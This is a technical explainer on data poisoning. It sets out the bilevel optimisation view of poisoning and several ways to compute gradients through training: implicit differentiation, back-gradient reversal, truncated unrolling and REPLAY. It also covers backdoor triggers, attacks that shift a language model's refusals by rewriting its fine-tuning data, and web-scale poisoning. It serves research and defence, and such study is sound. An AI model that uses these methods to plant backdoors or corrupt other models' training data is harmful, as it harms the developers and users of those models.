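# Data poisoning by differentiating through a model's training

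## Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The victim, who trains on the poisoned data, runs their own unmodified training code. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model poisoning" instead for attacks that also tamper with that code.

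Attackers can poison training data because developers gather much of it from places where anyone can write. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or reject its verdicts, so a malicious user could give it wrong answers. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that a Wikipedia campaign of 125 edits by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models behave on the topics of those edits.

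An attacker can poison a model without calculus, by mislabelling images or by publishing false claims and waiting for a crawler to collect them. In a more deliberate family of attacks, the attacker treats the victim's training run as a mathematical function from data to model. The attacker computes how the model would change if each poisoned example changed slightly, then edits the examples accordingly. Training data attribution, which tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, is based on the same calculation.

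Some background on training helps here. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss ℓ measures how badly the model does on one example, say an image x with the label y. Training usually starts from random parameters and repeats one step many times: take a small batch of examples, compute the gradient of their loss (the direction in which a change of θ would raise the loss fastest), and move θ a short way in the opposite direction:

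θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₜ)

The sum runs over the batch, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and the learning rate η scales the step. An example affects the model only through its own term in this sum. But each step changes the θ at which training computes the next gradient, so a small edit to one image can change every later step.

### Three goals

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes three goals of poisoning and illustrates them with a classifier that reads road signs. An accuracy-degrading attack makes the classifier worse on ordinary signs in general. A targeted attack makes it misread one or a few chosen stop signs as speed limits, while it reads other signs as before. With a backdoor, the classifier reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it reads them as speed limits. Unlike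 a targeted attacker, a backdoor attacker therefore has to alter the sign as well as the training data.

Researchers score targeted and backdoor attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. They score accuracy-degrading attacks by the loss in test accuracy, and neither measure can be converted into the other. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) consider the accuracy-degrading goal strictly harder than the other two, since the attacker must spoil predictions on test data they have never seen. Before this work, researchers had found it difficult even to reduce a deep network's accuracy by more than the percentage of data poisoned.

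### The bilevel problem

All three goals fit one formula:

maximise φ(θ(z)) over all z in Z, where θ(z) = A(D, z)

- **z** is the poisons: every number the attacker may set. For 1,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels that is about three million numbers.
- **D** is the clean data, which the attacker leaves as it is.
- **A** is the victim's training procedure, and **θ(z)** the parameters it returns after training on D and z together.
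- **φ** is the attacker's objective, a score for the finished model.
- **Z** is the set of poisons the attacker may use. It contains the poison budget (how many examples, or what share) and the limits on how far each example may change.

The function φ expresses the attacker's goal. To degrade accuracy, the attacker takes φ to be the average loss on a validation set, which stands in for the unseen test data. For a targeted attack, φ is high when the model gives the chosen image the wrong label that the attacker picked. Muñoz-González and colleagues also include the model's predictions on other examples. The attacker assigns a desired label to each validation example, false for the targets and true for the rest, and φ increases as the model's predictions match these labels more closely. A backdoor version differs only in that the target examples contain the trigger.

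Z matters as much as φ, because the significance of a successful attack depends on what Z allows. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, on top of a small bounded colour shift, and keeps every image's true label. This makes it a clean-label attack, which a person checking the labels would probably miss. Engstrom and colleagues let their attacker replace the pixels of 1,000 of 40,000 training examples (2.5%) with any valid values and change the labels as well. Because these constraints differ so much, comparing the results gives little evidence about which method is better.

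The problem is "bilevel" because one optimisation sits inside another. Training minimises the training loss, and the attacker's objective depends on where that minimisation ends up. To evaluate φ(θ(z)) even once, the attacker has to train a model. Trial and error is hopeless at this price: nudging three million numbers one at a time would take three million training runs for a single step of improvement. A gradient supplies all three million answers together, and the attacker can climb by repeating

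z ← Π( z + α · sign(dφ/dz) )

where α is a step size and Π moves any poison that has strayed outside Z back to the nearest allowed one. By the chain rule, dφ/dz is a product of two factors. One is how φ responds to the parameters, which ordinary backpropagation gives cheaply. The other, dθ/dz, is how the trained parameters respond to the poisons, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies there. Attackers either approximate it from the final model or follow it back through the steps of training.

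Many papers define θ(z) as the parameters that minimise the training loss. This works for simple models with one minimum. But as Muñoz-González and colleagues remark, a learning problem may have several solutions, and then the attacker must evaluate φ at the one that training found. Deep networks have a great many solutions, and the one a run reaches depends on its starting point and the order of the data. So for deep networks it is safer to define θ(z) as the parameters that the procedure A returns with every detail of A fixed, although an outsider rarely knows all of these details.

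### What the attacker knows

To compute dθ/dz exactly, an attacker needs the model's architecture, the clean data, the hyperparameters (such as learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data), the random seed that sets the initial parameters, and the order in which training visits the examples. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all of this. Cinà and colleagues concede that assuming perfect knowledge is often unrealistic, but value it as a worst case, which is useful for testing defences.

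Weaker attackers have to substitute for what they don't know. Muñoz-González and colleagues separate two cases. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm but not the training data collects similar data, and one who has the data but not the algorithm picks another algorithm. Either way, the attacker trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and crafts the poisons against it. The attack transfers if those poisons also work on the victim's model. In-between cases are common in practice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, mentions an attacker who can download a pretrained model but can't see the private data on which the victim will fine-tune it.

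Two of the unknowns, the seed and the data order, are peculiar in that the victim does not know them in advance either. Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on a single surrogate network overfit to that network's weights at that moment of training, and failed to steer freshly initialised networks. The attacker's real objective is then an average,

maximise the mean of φ(θᵣ(z)) over random draws r,

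where each r is one combination of initial parameters and data order. Huang and colleagues approximate it with 24 surrogates at different stages of training, which they restart from new random parameters as they go. For such an attacker the exact gradient through one particular run can be the wrong thing to follow, however precisely it is computed, because it includes whatever was peculiar to that run.

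Poisons can also transfer only partly, or not at all, for mathematical reasons. Standard training often gives gradients too erratic to use for optimisation, so Engstrom and colleagues crafted their poisons against a training routine they had altered to respond more smoothly. The poisons lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on that routine and by about 10 on the corresponding standard one, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

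Real attackers may not have all of this knowledge. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on poisoning language models assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. At the other extreme, the attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) has no access to code, data or weights, and cannot tell which web pages the victim will collect. That attacker's poison budget therefore depends on chance, and the attacker can at best estimate dθ/dz using surrogates.

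### Training data attribution

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. Each training example i gets a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i. Training with weights w produces parameters θ(w), and f(w) = φ(θ(w)) is some output of the resulting model, such as its loss on one test image. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines predictive data attribution as constructing a formula that quickly approximates f(w) without retraining.

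The standard formula is a linear approximation. The influence function is the derivative of f with respect to each data weight, taken where all weights equal 1. It measures how the output would respond to counting example i very slightly more. The predicted effect of deleting a group of examples is minus the sum of their influences. Metagradient is a more general term for the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training. An influence function is the metagradient for data weights, and dφ/dz is the metagradient for the content of the poisons.

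To check an attribution method one has to retrain. The usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, set it out for a single test query:

1. Draw many random groups of training examples, each a fixed share of the data.
2. For each group, retrain without it and record the true change in the model's output.
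3. Compute the change that the attribution method predicts for the same group.
4. Take the rank correlation between predicted and true changes, then average over queries.

A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance. The score measures only the ranking, so a method can score 1 even if its predictions are ten times too large.

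Randomness in training also limits attribution. If each retraining starts from a new seed, outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the data, and no attribution method can predict that variation. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial parameters and the data order, then asking how this specific model would have turned out on different data. An attacker can't do this when the victim trains with a new seed, so poisoning is the harder test in that respect.

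### Nearly the same derivative

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, put the two problems side by side. They assume a model whose training loss has a single minimum and whose training reaches it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how stiffly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Then, up to a constant factor for the size of the dataset:

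- changing the weight of an example (x, y) changes φ at the rate −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y);
- changing its content x changes φ at the rate −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∂∇ℓ(x, y)/∂x.

The weight formula and the content formula differ only in their last factor. Koh and Liang derive the content formula from the weight formula by treating an edit as lowering the weight of the old example and raising the weight of the edited one by the same amount. They used the result to craft poisoned images, and observed that for continuous data their attack is equivalent to one that Battista Biggio and co-workers had devised in 2012, without reference to influence, for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the reversal and uses influence-function approximations built for attribution to edit training documents. A calculation that follows the whole training run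 has the same structure. It goes backwards through the same steps and, at each one, differentiates the update with respect to either the example weights or the pixels.

The last factor still matters because editing an example can change the model even when deleting it would not. In linear regression with the loss ½(θ·x − y)², the gradient is (θ·x − y)x. If the model fits an example exactly, that gradient is zero, and deleting the example changes nothing. But the derivative of the gradient with respect to x is then xθᵀ, which is generally not zero, so editing the example does change the model.

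Something similar seems to happen in language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in the same examples strongly shifted the models' behaviour in either intended direction, and by more than replacing the responses in random examples. The experiment does not test the content formula, because replacing whole responses is too large a change for a derivative to approximate. It does suggest that influence scores can help select examples to attack even when they poorly predict the effect of reweighting those examples, which is what they formally measure.

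A successful attack may show only that the derivative was good enough to increase φ, not that it was accurate. For a small enough step, φ rises whenever the step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient, and an estimate can meet that condition even if a large share of its entries are wrong. The update above uses only the signs of the entries, and many attackers recompute the gradient after each step, which corrects earlier mistakes. Some attacks don't use a gradient through training at all. Cinà and colleagues describe a simple heuristic that did well against linear classifiers with less computation. A failed attack doesn't necessarily show that the derivative was inaccurate either, since an accurate derivative of the surrogate's training may be a bad guide to the victim's.

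## Ways to compute a gradient through training

Researchers have four main ways to compute dφ/dz, the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisons. Implicit differentiation uses only the finished model and assumes training ended at a minimum of the loss. Back-gradient optimisation runs the training updates in reverse to recover earlier parameters. Truncated unrolling differentiates through the last few steps and ignores the rest. REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, re-runs stretches of training to differentiate through every step exactly.

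For the same model these methods can give different gradients. A training run small enough to work out by hand shows why.

### A model with one parameter

Let the model be a single number θ that starts at 0, and let the two training examples consist of nothing but a label. The clean label is 1 and the poison label is p. The loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)², which has the gradient θ − y. If every batch contains both examples and the learning rate is 0.25, each step is

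θ := θ − 0.25[(θ − 1) + (θ − p)] = 0.5θ + 0.25(1 + p)

The attacker's objective is φ = θ²/2, and the poison starts at p = 1, as a copy of the clean example. The victim trains for two steps, which take θ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

After the two steps, θ₂ = 0.375(1 + p). The derivative of θ₂ with respect to p is 0.375, and the derivative of φ with respect to θ₂ is θ₂, which is 0.75 here, so the correct gradient for this run is 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.28125. Realistic training has no such closed formula, so the attacker must get the gradient some other way.

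### Implicit differentiation

Let L(θ, z) be the total training loss on the clean data and the poisons together. At a minimum θ* the slope of the loss is zero:

∇L(θ*(z), z) = 0

This holds for every z, so it must stay true when the attacker edits the poisons. An edit changes the gradient at the old minimum at the rate C = ∂∇L/∂z. The parameters then have to move until they cancel that change, and moving them changes the gradient at the rate H, the matrix of second derivatives of L. This leads to Koh and Liang's formula for edited examples:

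H · dθ*/dz + C = 0, which gives dφ/dz = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ C

In the example, H = 2 and C = −1, so the minimum moves by 0.5 per unit of p. At the minimum, θ* = 1, the formula gives a gradient of 0.5. This is correct for a victim who trains to convergence, but 78% too large for one who stops after two steps. If the attacker replaces θ* with the victim's actual parameter after two steps, 0.75, the formula gives 0.375, which is still a third too large.

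The matrix H makes the direct calculation expensive. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that for M parameters it takes memory of order M² and time of order M³. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries and fills about 4 terabytes. A rearrangement avoids most of this. The attacker first solves Hv = ∇φ for a single vector v, then computes −vᵀC. The usual solver, conjugate gradients, uses H only in products Hu with some vector u, and two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate such a product:

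Hu ≈ [∇L(θ + ru) − ∇L(θ)] / r, for a small number r

Memory use then falls to a few vectors the size of the model. The running time depends on how many products the solver needs. That number is large when the curvature given by H is high in some directions and near zero in others.

The derivation assumes an exact minimum and an exact solution of the linear system, but in practice the attacker can only approximate both. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, met this problem with image models that make each prediction by minimising a function. On a small test problem, Domke tried error tolerances from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁴ was the loosest that avoided bad search directions. In a larger denoising experiment, the method was slow, and the training loss sometimes rose after Domke added filters to the model, because the minimisation had not fully converged.

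Deep networks violate the assumptions more seriously. Training normally stops before the gradient reaches zero, and H may have no inverse. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, with a curvature of 10⁻⁶ for example, the inverse multiplies any component in that direction by a million. According to Engstrom and colleagues, implicit methods have no guarantee of correctness in this setting. They also cannot provide a gradient for the learning rate, because it does not appear in the loss. Poisons do appear in the loss, so an attacker can still use the formula, but only as an approximation of unknown quality.

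### The chain rule through the steps of training

The other three methods differentiate through the actual training run, without assuming that it converged. Let sₜ be the training state after t steps, which includes the parameters and anything the optimiser carries from one step to the next. Each step is a function sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z). The poisons may enter at any step, and a change at one step passes through all the later steps before it reaches the finished model.

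Reverse-mode differentiation, the principle of ordinary backpropagation, adds up these effects from the end of training to the start. In the notation of Engstrom and colleagues it uses two quantities:

- **Aₜ** is the derivative of φ with respect to the state sₜ (it has nothing to do with the training procedure A). At the end of training, A_T is the derivative of φ at the final model. For earlier states, Aₜ = Aₜ₊₁ · ∂hₜ/∂sₜ.
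- **Bₜ** is the part of the gradient that comes from the poisons' direct effect on the step that produced sₜ. It equals Aₜ · ∂hₜ₋₁/∂z.

The gradient is the sum of these parts:

dφ/dz = B₁ + B₂ + … + B_T

For plain gradient descent, ∂hₜ/∂sₜ is I − ηHₜ and ∂hₜ/∂z is −ηCₜ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ and Cₜ are H and C evaluated at the parameters at step t. Computing the gradient requires only the products of these matrices with a vector, so the matrices themselves don't have to be written out.

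In the one-parameter example, each step multiplies the old θ by 0.5 and adds 0.25 per unit of p. The backward pass starts with A₂ = 0.75, so B₂ = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. One step earlier, A₁ = 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and B₁ = 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.09375. B₁ and B₂ add up to 0.28125, as expected.

The same calculation also accounts for data order. Suppose the victim trains on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, so that each step is θ := 0.5θ + 0.5y. If the poison comes first, the later step on the clean example halves its effect, and the final θ moves by 0.25 per unit of p. If the poison comes last, the final θ moves by 0.5 per unit of p. At p = 1 both orders end at θ = 0.75, but the gradient of φ is 0.1875 with the poison first and 0.375 with it last. No method that uses only the finished model and the loss can distinguish the two orders. An attacker who doesn't know the order might take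 the average gradient, 0.28125.

The optimiser also matters. Many developers train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients, and those averages are part of the training state. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), a paper on generating training text with metagradients, reports that using Adam for the target model was essential when computing the metagradient, even for a single training step. The paper's supporting theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it does not explain this finding.

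The number of training steps should be fixed in advance. Domke points out that if training stops when the loss crosses a threshold, the result may not be differentiable, since a tiny edit can add or remove a whole step.

The difficulty with the recurrence is memory. Each backward step uses the state at that point of the run, but the run produces the states in the opposite order. Domke stored them all, which was reasonable for a handful of steps. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) considered a network with about a gigabyte of parameters, trained for tens of thousands of steps. Storing every state would take tens of terabytes. Letting standard software differentiate the whole run as one program needs even more memory, because the software also stores the intermediate results within every step. Engstrom and colleagues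 estimate that this would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits.

Differentiating forwards avoids storing the training history. The attacker keeps a matrix of derivatives dθₜ/dz and updates it at each training step. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes this method for tuning hyperparameters while training is still under way. It works well for a few learning rates. But the matrix has one column for every number the attacker may set, and the computation grows in proportion. For three million pixel values, the forward method would take about as much computation as nudging the pixels one at a time and retraining after each change.

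### Back-gradient optimisation

If the attacker could work out each state from the one after it, there would be no need to store any of them. Maclaurin and colleagues showed how to do this for gradient descent with momentum, in which the parameters have a velocity v that decays by a factor γ at each step:

v := γv − (1 − γ)g

θ := θ + ηv

Here g is the gradient at the current θ. The method undoes a step by subtracting ηv from θ, which gives the earlier position. It then computes g there and solves the first line for the earlier velocity, (v + (1 − γ)g)/γ. This is possible because the velocity records the direction in which the parameters moved. Like training, the method takes time proportional to the number of steps.

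The reversal is perfect in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it "fails utterly", as Maclaurin and colleagues put it. Multiplying the velocity by γ during training rounds off its last digits, and the reversal magnifies that rounding error each time it divides by γ. With γ = 0.9, a hundred backward steps magnify an error about 38,000 times. A deeper reason is that good training leads many starting points to nearly the same result, and so destroys the information about where it began.

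"Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning" saves memory by storing only the digits that each training step loses to rounding. It represents the parameters and velocities as 64-bit integers and packs the remainder of each division into a buffer. This takes about 200 times less memory than storing every state when the momentum decay γ is 0.9, and about a thousand times less when γ is 0.98. The paper mostly uses the gradients to tune hyperparameters, but one experiment starts from ten blank images and adjusts every pixel until a network trained on them does well on handwritten digits. An attacker can use the same gradient with its sign reversed to change the training data so that the network does worse.

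Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the idea to poisoning, in a simpler form without momentum or stored digits:

1. Train for T steps and keep only the final θ. Set a vector a to the gradient of φ at this θ, and start the running total for dφ/dz at zero.
2. Subtract η·aᵀC from the total.
3. Replace a with a − ηHa.
4. Move the parameters back one step by θ := θ + η∇L(θ).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are undone.

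The algorithm stores only a few vectors, however long the run is, but step 4 is approximate. The forward step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker no longer has, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later ones. In the one-parameter example, it goes back from 0.75 to 0.625 and then to 0.4375, whereas the true states were 0.5 and 0. The gradient is still exactly 0.28125, but only because H and C are constant in this example. In a neural network they vary with the parameters, so errors in the recovered states cause errors in the gradient.

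Each backward step adds an error of roughly η² times H∇L, which is small if the learning rate η is small. Errors from earlier steps also grow as the reversal continues, even when the reversal is mathematically exact. In the example, each forward step halves the distance between two runs, so each backward step doubles it, and after 50 backward steps a rounding error is about 10¹⁵ times as large. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided long reversals by training the surrogate for only 60 to 200 steps, depending on the model. The resulting gradient is for a briefly trained model and may not suit the victim's fully trained one.

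They credit the reversal to both earlier papers, but Domke's published algorithms for gradient descent and momentum go back through the saved states. Engstrom and colleagues reject reversal for large networks because it restricts the choice of optimiser and suffers from numerical problems. They consider plain stochastic gradient descent, for example, not reversible.

### Truncated unrolling

The attacker can save memory and compute by keeping only the last K terms of the sum, B_T, B_T₋₁ and so on, and treating the state before them as fixed. The attacker then stores K states and does K backward steps. In the example, unrolling only the last of the two steps gives 0.1875, which omits the third of the full gradient that comes from the poison's effect through the first step.

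Huang and colleagues unroll two steps. Starting from some partly trained parameters θ₀, they compute

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀, z)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(θ₁, z)

and then change the poisons in the direction that improves φ(θ₂). They repeat this from many points of training, so what they optimise is a short-term nudge that should help wherever in the run the victim happens to meet the poisons.

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, worked out when the discarded terms are small. If the training loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, with curvature at least μ in every direction, and the learning rate is small enough, the error is at most

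(1 − ημ)ᴷ / (ημ) × (length of ∇φ) × (largest direct effect of the poisons on one step)

So the error shrinks exponentially as K grows. In the example, ημ = 0.5, so each extra step halves the error. If training had converged, unrolling one, two and three steps would give 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, which approach the full value of 0.5.

These numbers also connect truncated unrolling to implicit differentiation. Near a minimum, the inverse of H is an infinite sum,

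H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]

and unrolling K steps keeps its first K terms. If the attacker really has a minimum, conjugate gradients are the better way to the same answer. Shaban and colleagues compare the error rates, which depend on the ratio κ of the largest to the smallest curvature: (1 − 1/κ)ᴷ for unrolling and (1 − 1/√κ)ᴷ for conjugate gradients. With κ = 10,000 and K = 100, the first factor is still 0.99, while the second has dropped to 0.37. They prefer unrolling all the same, since it doesn't require the minimum that attackers rarely have.

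Huang and colleagues cite this analysis to justify unrolling only two steps, but it offers little support for doing so with deep networks. When the loss is bowl-shaped only near the end of training, the bound contains an additional factor of 2 to the power T − K + 1. For a run of a thousand steps, that factor is so large that the bound provides no useful guarantee.

A second theorem by Shaban and colleagues is closer to what an attacker needs. It shows that, under certain conditions, even one unrolled step gives a direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. One condition is that changes to the poisons can push the parameters in every direction, which is impossible when the model has more parameters than there are numbers in the poisons. The same paper constructs a problem on which truncation never converges to a solution, but unlike ordinary poisoning objectives, the objective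 in that problem depends on z directly as well as through the trained model.

Early steps may also make the gradient less accurate. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand, 2022) shows that, for simple quadratic losses, the derivative from unrolling can move away from the derivative of the minimum before it approaches it. With a large learning rate, the derivative eventually converges fast, but its error may first grow for many steps. A small learning rate avoids this growth but converges slowly. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) extends the analysis beyond quadratics. If each training step shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor ρ, its bound on the derivative's error after k steps contains a term proportional to kρᵏ⁻¹. With ρ = 0.99, this term grows for about a hundred steps before it shrinks. The error grows because the early parameters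 are far from the minimum, so the second derivatives computed there differ from those at the minimum. Leaving the early steps out of the differentiation reduces the error and saves memory.

That argument applies to an attacker who wants the derivative of the converged minimum. If the victim stops after T steps, the correct derivative is the one through those T steps, and its difference from the derivative of the minimum is not an error. In the example, 0.28125 and 0.5 are both correct, for victims who train for different lengths of time.

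Experiments suggest that differentiating through a few steps can be enough but that one is too few. Huang and colleagues found that one unrolled step gave worse poisons, two to nine gave about equally good ones, and twelve gave slightly better ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used metagradients to choose weights for training examples, with models of up to billions of parameters. They divided each training run into 1, 10 or 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time. Segments of only a few steps made the results significantly worse, which they think may partly explain earlier failures with this kind of method. *DataMIL* (2025), which selects training data for robots, computes metagradients over only the last 100 steps of runs of 1,100 to 5,100 steps, because differentiating through the full run would take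 too much computation. These last two papers aren't about poisoning, but both use the same backward recurrence.

Truncation fails most clearly when the poisons fall outside the window. In the single-example version of the toy run, with the poison first and the clean example last, unrolling only the last step gives a gradient of zero, even though the poison affects the result. Differentiating only the last few steps of one long run therefore leaves out every example that training used only before those steps. Starting from many points of the run, as Huang and colleagues do, reduces this problem but still leaves out long-term effects.

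### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues compute the whole sum without storing the whole run. If training is deterministic, the attacker can recover any state by starting from an earlier saved one and repeating the steps in between. REPLAY arranges the saved states in a tree so that few of them are in memory at any time. Each level of the tree splits a stretch of training into k parts. For a run of 1,000 steps and k = 10, it works like this:

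1. Train to the end and compute A_T from the final model.
2. Run training again, saving the state at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
3. Starting from step 900, repeat the last hundred steps and save every tenth state: 900, 910, up to 990.
4. Starting from step 990, repeat the last ten steps and save every state. Apply the recurrence backwards through them, adding up the Bₜ, and delete them.
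5. Do the same from step 980, then 970, and continue. When the last hundred steps are done, delete their saved states and move to step 800.

At most ten states from each of three levels are in memory together, about 30 in all. Each level repeats the whole of training once in total, so with the initial run there are four runs. In general, REPLAY stores about k·log_k(T) states and takes 1 + log_k(T) training runs. The choice of k trades memory for time:

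| Scheme for 1,000 steps | States in memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1,000 | 1 |
| Save every 32nd state and fill one gap at a time | about 64 | 2 |
| REPLAY with k = 10 | about 30 | 4 |
| REPLAY with k = 2 | about 20 | 11 |

For a model whose state takes up one gigabyte, the first scheme requires a terabyte and the third 30 gigabytes. The general idea, called checkpointing, is old. Domke mentioned a version with logarithmic storage in 2012, while Maclaurin and colleagues dismissed ordinary checkpointing as needing too much memory for large networks. Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to apply this particular version to gradients through model training. They report exact metagradients for models of up to two billion parameters. Others have since used the method for purposes other than attack. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, uses it to estimate how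 each demonstration affects a policy that learns by imitation.

The result is exact only if every repetition reproduces the original run, so the attacker must fix the data order, the random distortions of training images and all other randomness. The method is also slow. Besides the repeated training, each backward step has to differentiate a calculation that already contains a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass alone. The backward step also requires higher numerical precision than much of modern training, and cannot yet use some of the software that speeds up ordinary training. Each update to the poisons needs a new gradient. At four training runs per gradient, a hundred updates take 400 runs, not counting the backward steps.

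### Infinite and useless gradients

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. The computation was correct, and the problem came from the function being differentiated.

Infinite values can arise because the recurrence multiplies Aₜ by one matrix after another. For plain gradient descent, a direction with curvature λ contributes a factor of 1 − ηλ. In the toy example this factor is 0.5, so old influences fade. But a deep network's loss also has directions of negative curvature, where the factor exceeds 1 and small differences grow. A factor of 1.1 compounded over 1,000 steps is about 10⁴¹, which is too large for the usual 32-bit format and overflows to infinity. Training can still go well in such a case, because two runs that start almost identically may drift far apart and both end with a low loss.

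With Adam, a parameter that has received no gradient so far can also make the metagradient blow up. Adam divides each step by the square root of an average of squared gradients, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero. Engstrom and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant inside the root.

A gradient may be finite and exact but still useless. For example, the function f(z) = z + 0.001·sin(1,000,000z) looks like a straight line with slope 1 at large scales, but its derivative swings between −999 and 1,001. The derivative approximates f well only for changes in z smaller than about a millionth, so it is almost no help to an attacker who changes a pixel by a visible amount.

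A gradient computed through training can be uninformative when the training is chaotic. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a small network for 50 steps at many different learning rates and plotted the final loss. The curve was smooth at low rates but became so jagged at high rates that its gradient no longer indicated the overall trend in the loss. For this reason, they started from low learning rates and stopped the optimisation when the metagradients began to grow. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure in recurrent neural networks and physics simulations, so it is a general risk of differentiating through long repeated calculations, and more precise differentiation does not fix it.

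### Metasmoothness

In optimisation theory, a function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For such a function, a gradient step of size 1/β is certain to bring an improvement of at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β). Engstrom and colleagues carry the idea over to training. Their basic measure of metasmoothness trains models on slightly different data and computes how fast the slope of the output changes along one direction. A low value means that the slope is steady. But a value of 200, say, is hard to interpret, and it depends on which output the attacker cares about. For practical use they therefore devised a test on the parameters themselves, which takes three training runs:

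1. Pick a random direction v in which to change the training images, and a small distance δ.
2. Train three models with identical randomness, on the data z, z + δv and z + 2δv. Call their parameters θ⁽⁰⁾, θ⁽¹⁾ and θ⁽²⁾.
3. For each parameter, compare the change from θ⁽⁰⁾ to θ⁽¹⁾ with the change from θ⁽¹⁾ to θ⁽²⁾. Score 1 if the two have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs.
4. Average the scores, giving each parameter a weight in proportion to its total change from θ⁽⁰⁾ to θ⁽²⁾.

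The score lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if every parameter keeps moving in the direction it started, as θ does in the toy example. If the three models ended up in unrelated places, agreements and disagreements would roughly cancel and the score would be near 0. The test never computes a metagradient, so errors in the differentiation code cannot cause a poor score.

The score is measured along one random direction from one starting point, whereas an attack follows a very particular direction. It was still informative when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to many ways of training a ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They then used metagradients to raise the validation loss, and succeeded more with training routines that had higher scores.

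Standard routines did poorly on the test. Several changes raised the score or formed part of the smoother routine used for poisoning:

- Batch normalisation before the activations instead of after them. Batch normalisation rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread within each batch, and the activations are the nonlinear functions between layers.
- Scaled-down outputs. Dividing the network's final outputs by about ten makes the loss respond less sharply to changes in the last layer.
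- Greater width, meaning more units in each layer.
- Average pooling instead of max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each patch of an image, so a tiny edit can switch which value gets through. An average has no such switch.

The first two were crucial, and batch size also mattered. With Adam, the score also depends on the learning rate and on the constant inside the square root. The changes reduced accuracy only slightly. The most accurate routines were not always metasmooth, but the most metasmooth ones came close to the best accuracy. A developer who wanted to select data with metagradients could adopt these changes, but an attacker can adopt them only in the surrogate.

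## Experiments on linear models and small networks

Most of these difficulties disappear when the victim is a linear model, because training usually gets very close to a single minimum, where implicit differentiation gives the correct gradient. Experiments on linear models can therefore show whether gradient-based poisoning works when the gradient is correct, but not whether an attacker could get a useful gradient for a large network.

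### Support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacks a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and tries to leave an empty margin on both sides of it. Only the examples on the edge of the margin or past it, the support vectors, affect where the boundary goes. Each support vector has a weight, and when the attacker moves a poison slightly, the weights change so that the examples on the edge of the margin stay there. This condition gives one linear equation for each of those examples and one for the boundary's offset. By solving these equations, the attacker can compute exactly how the boundary responds, and so how the loss on a validation set changes.

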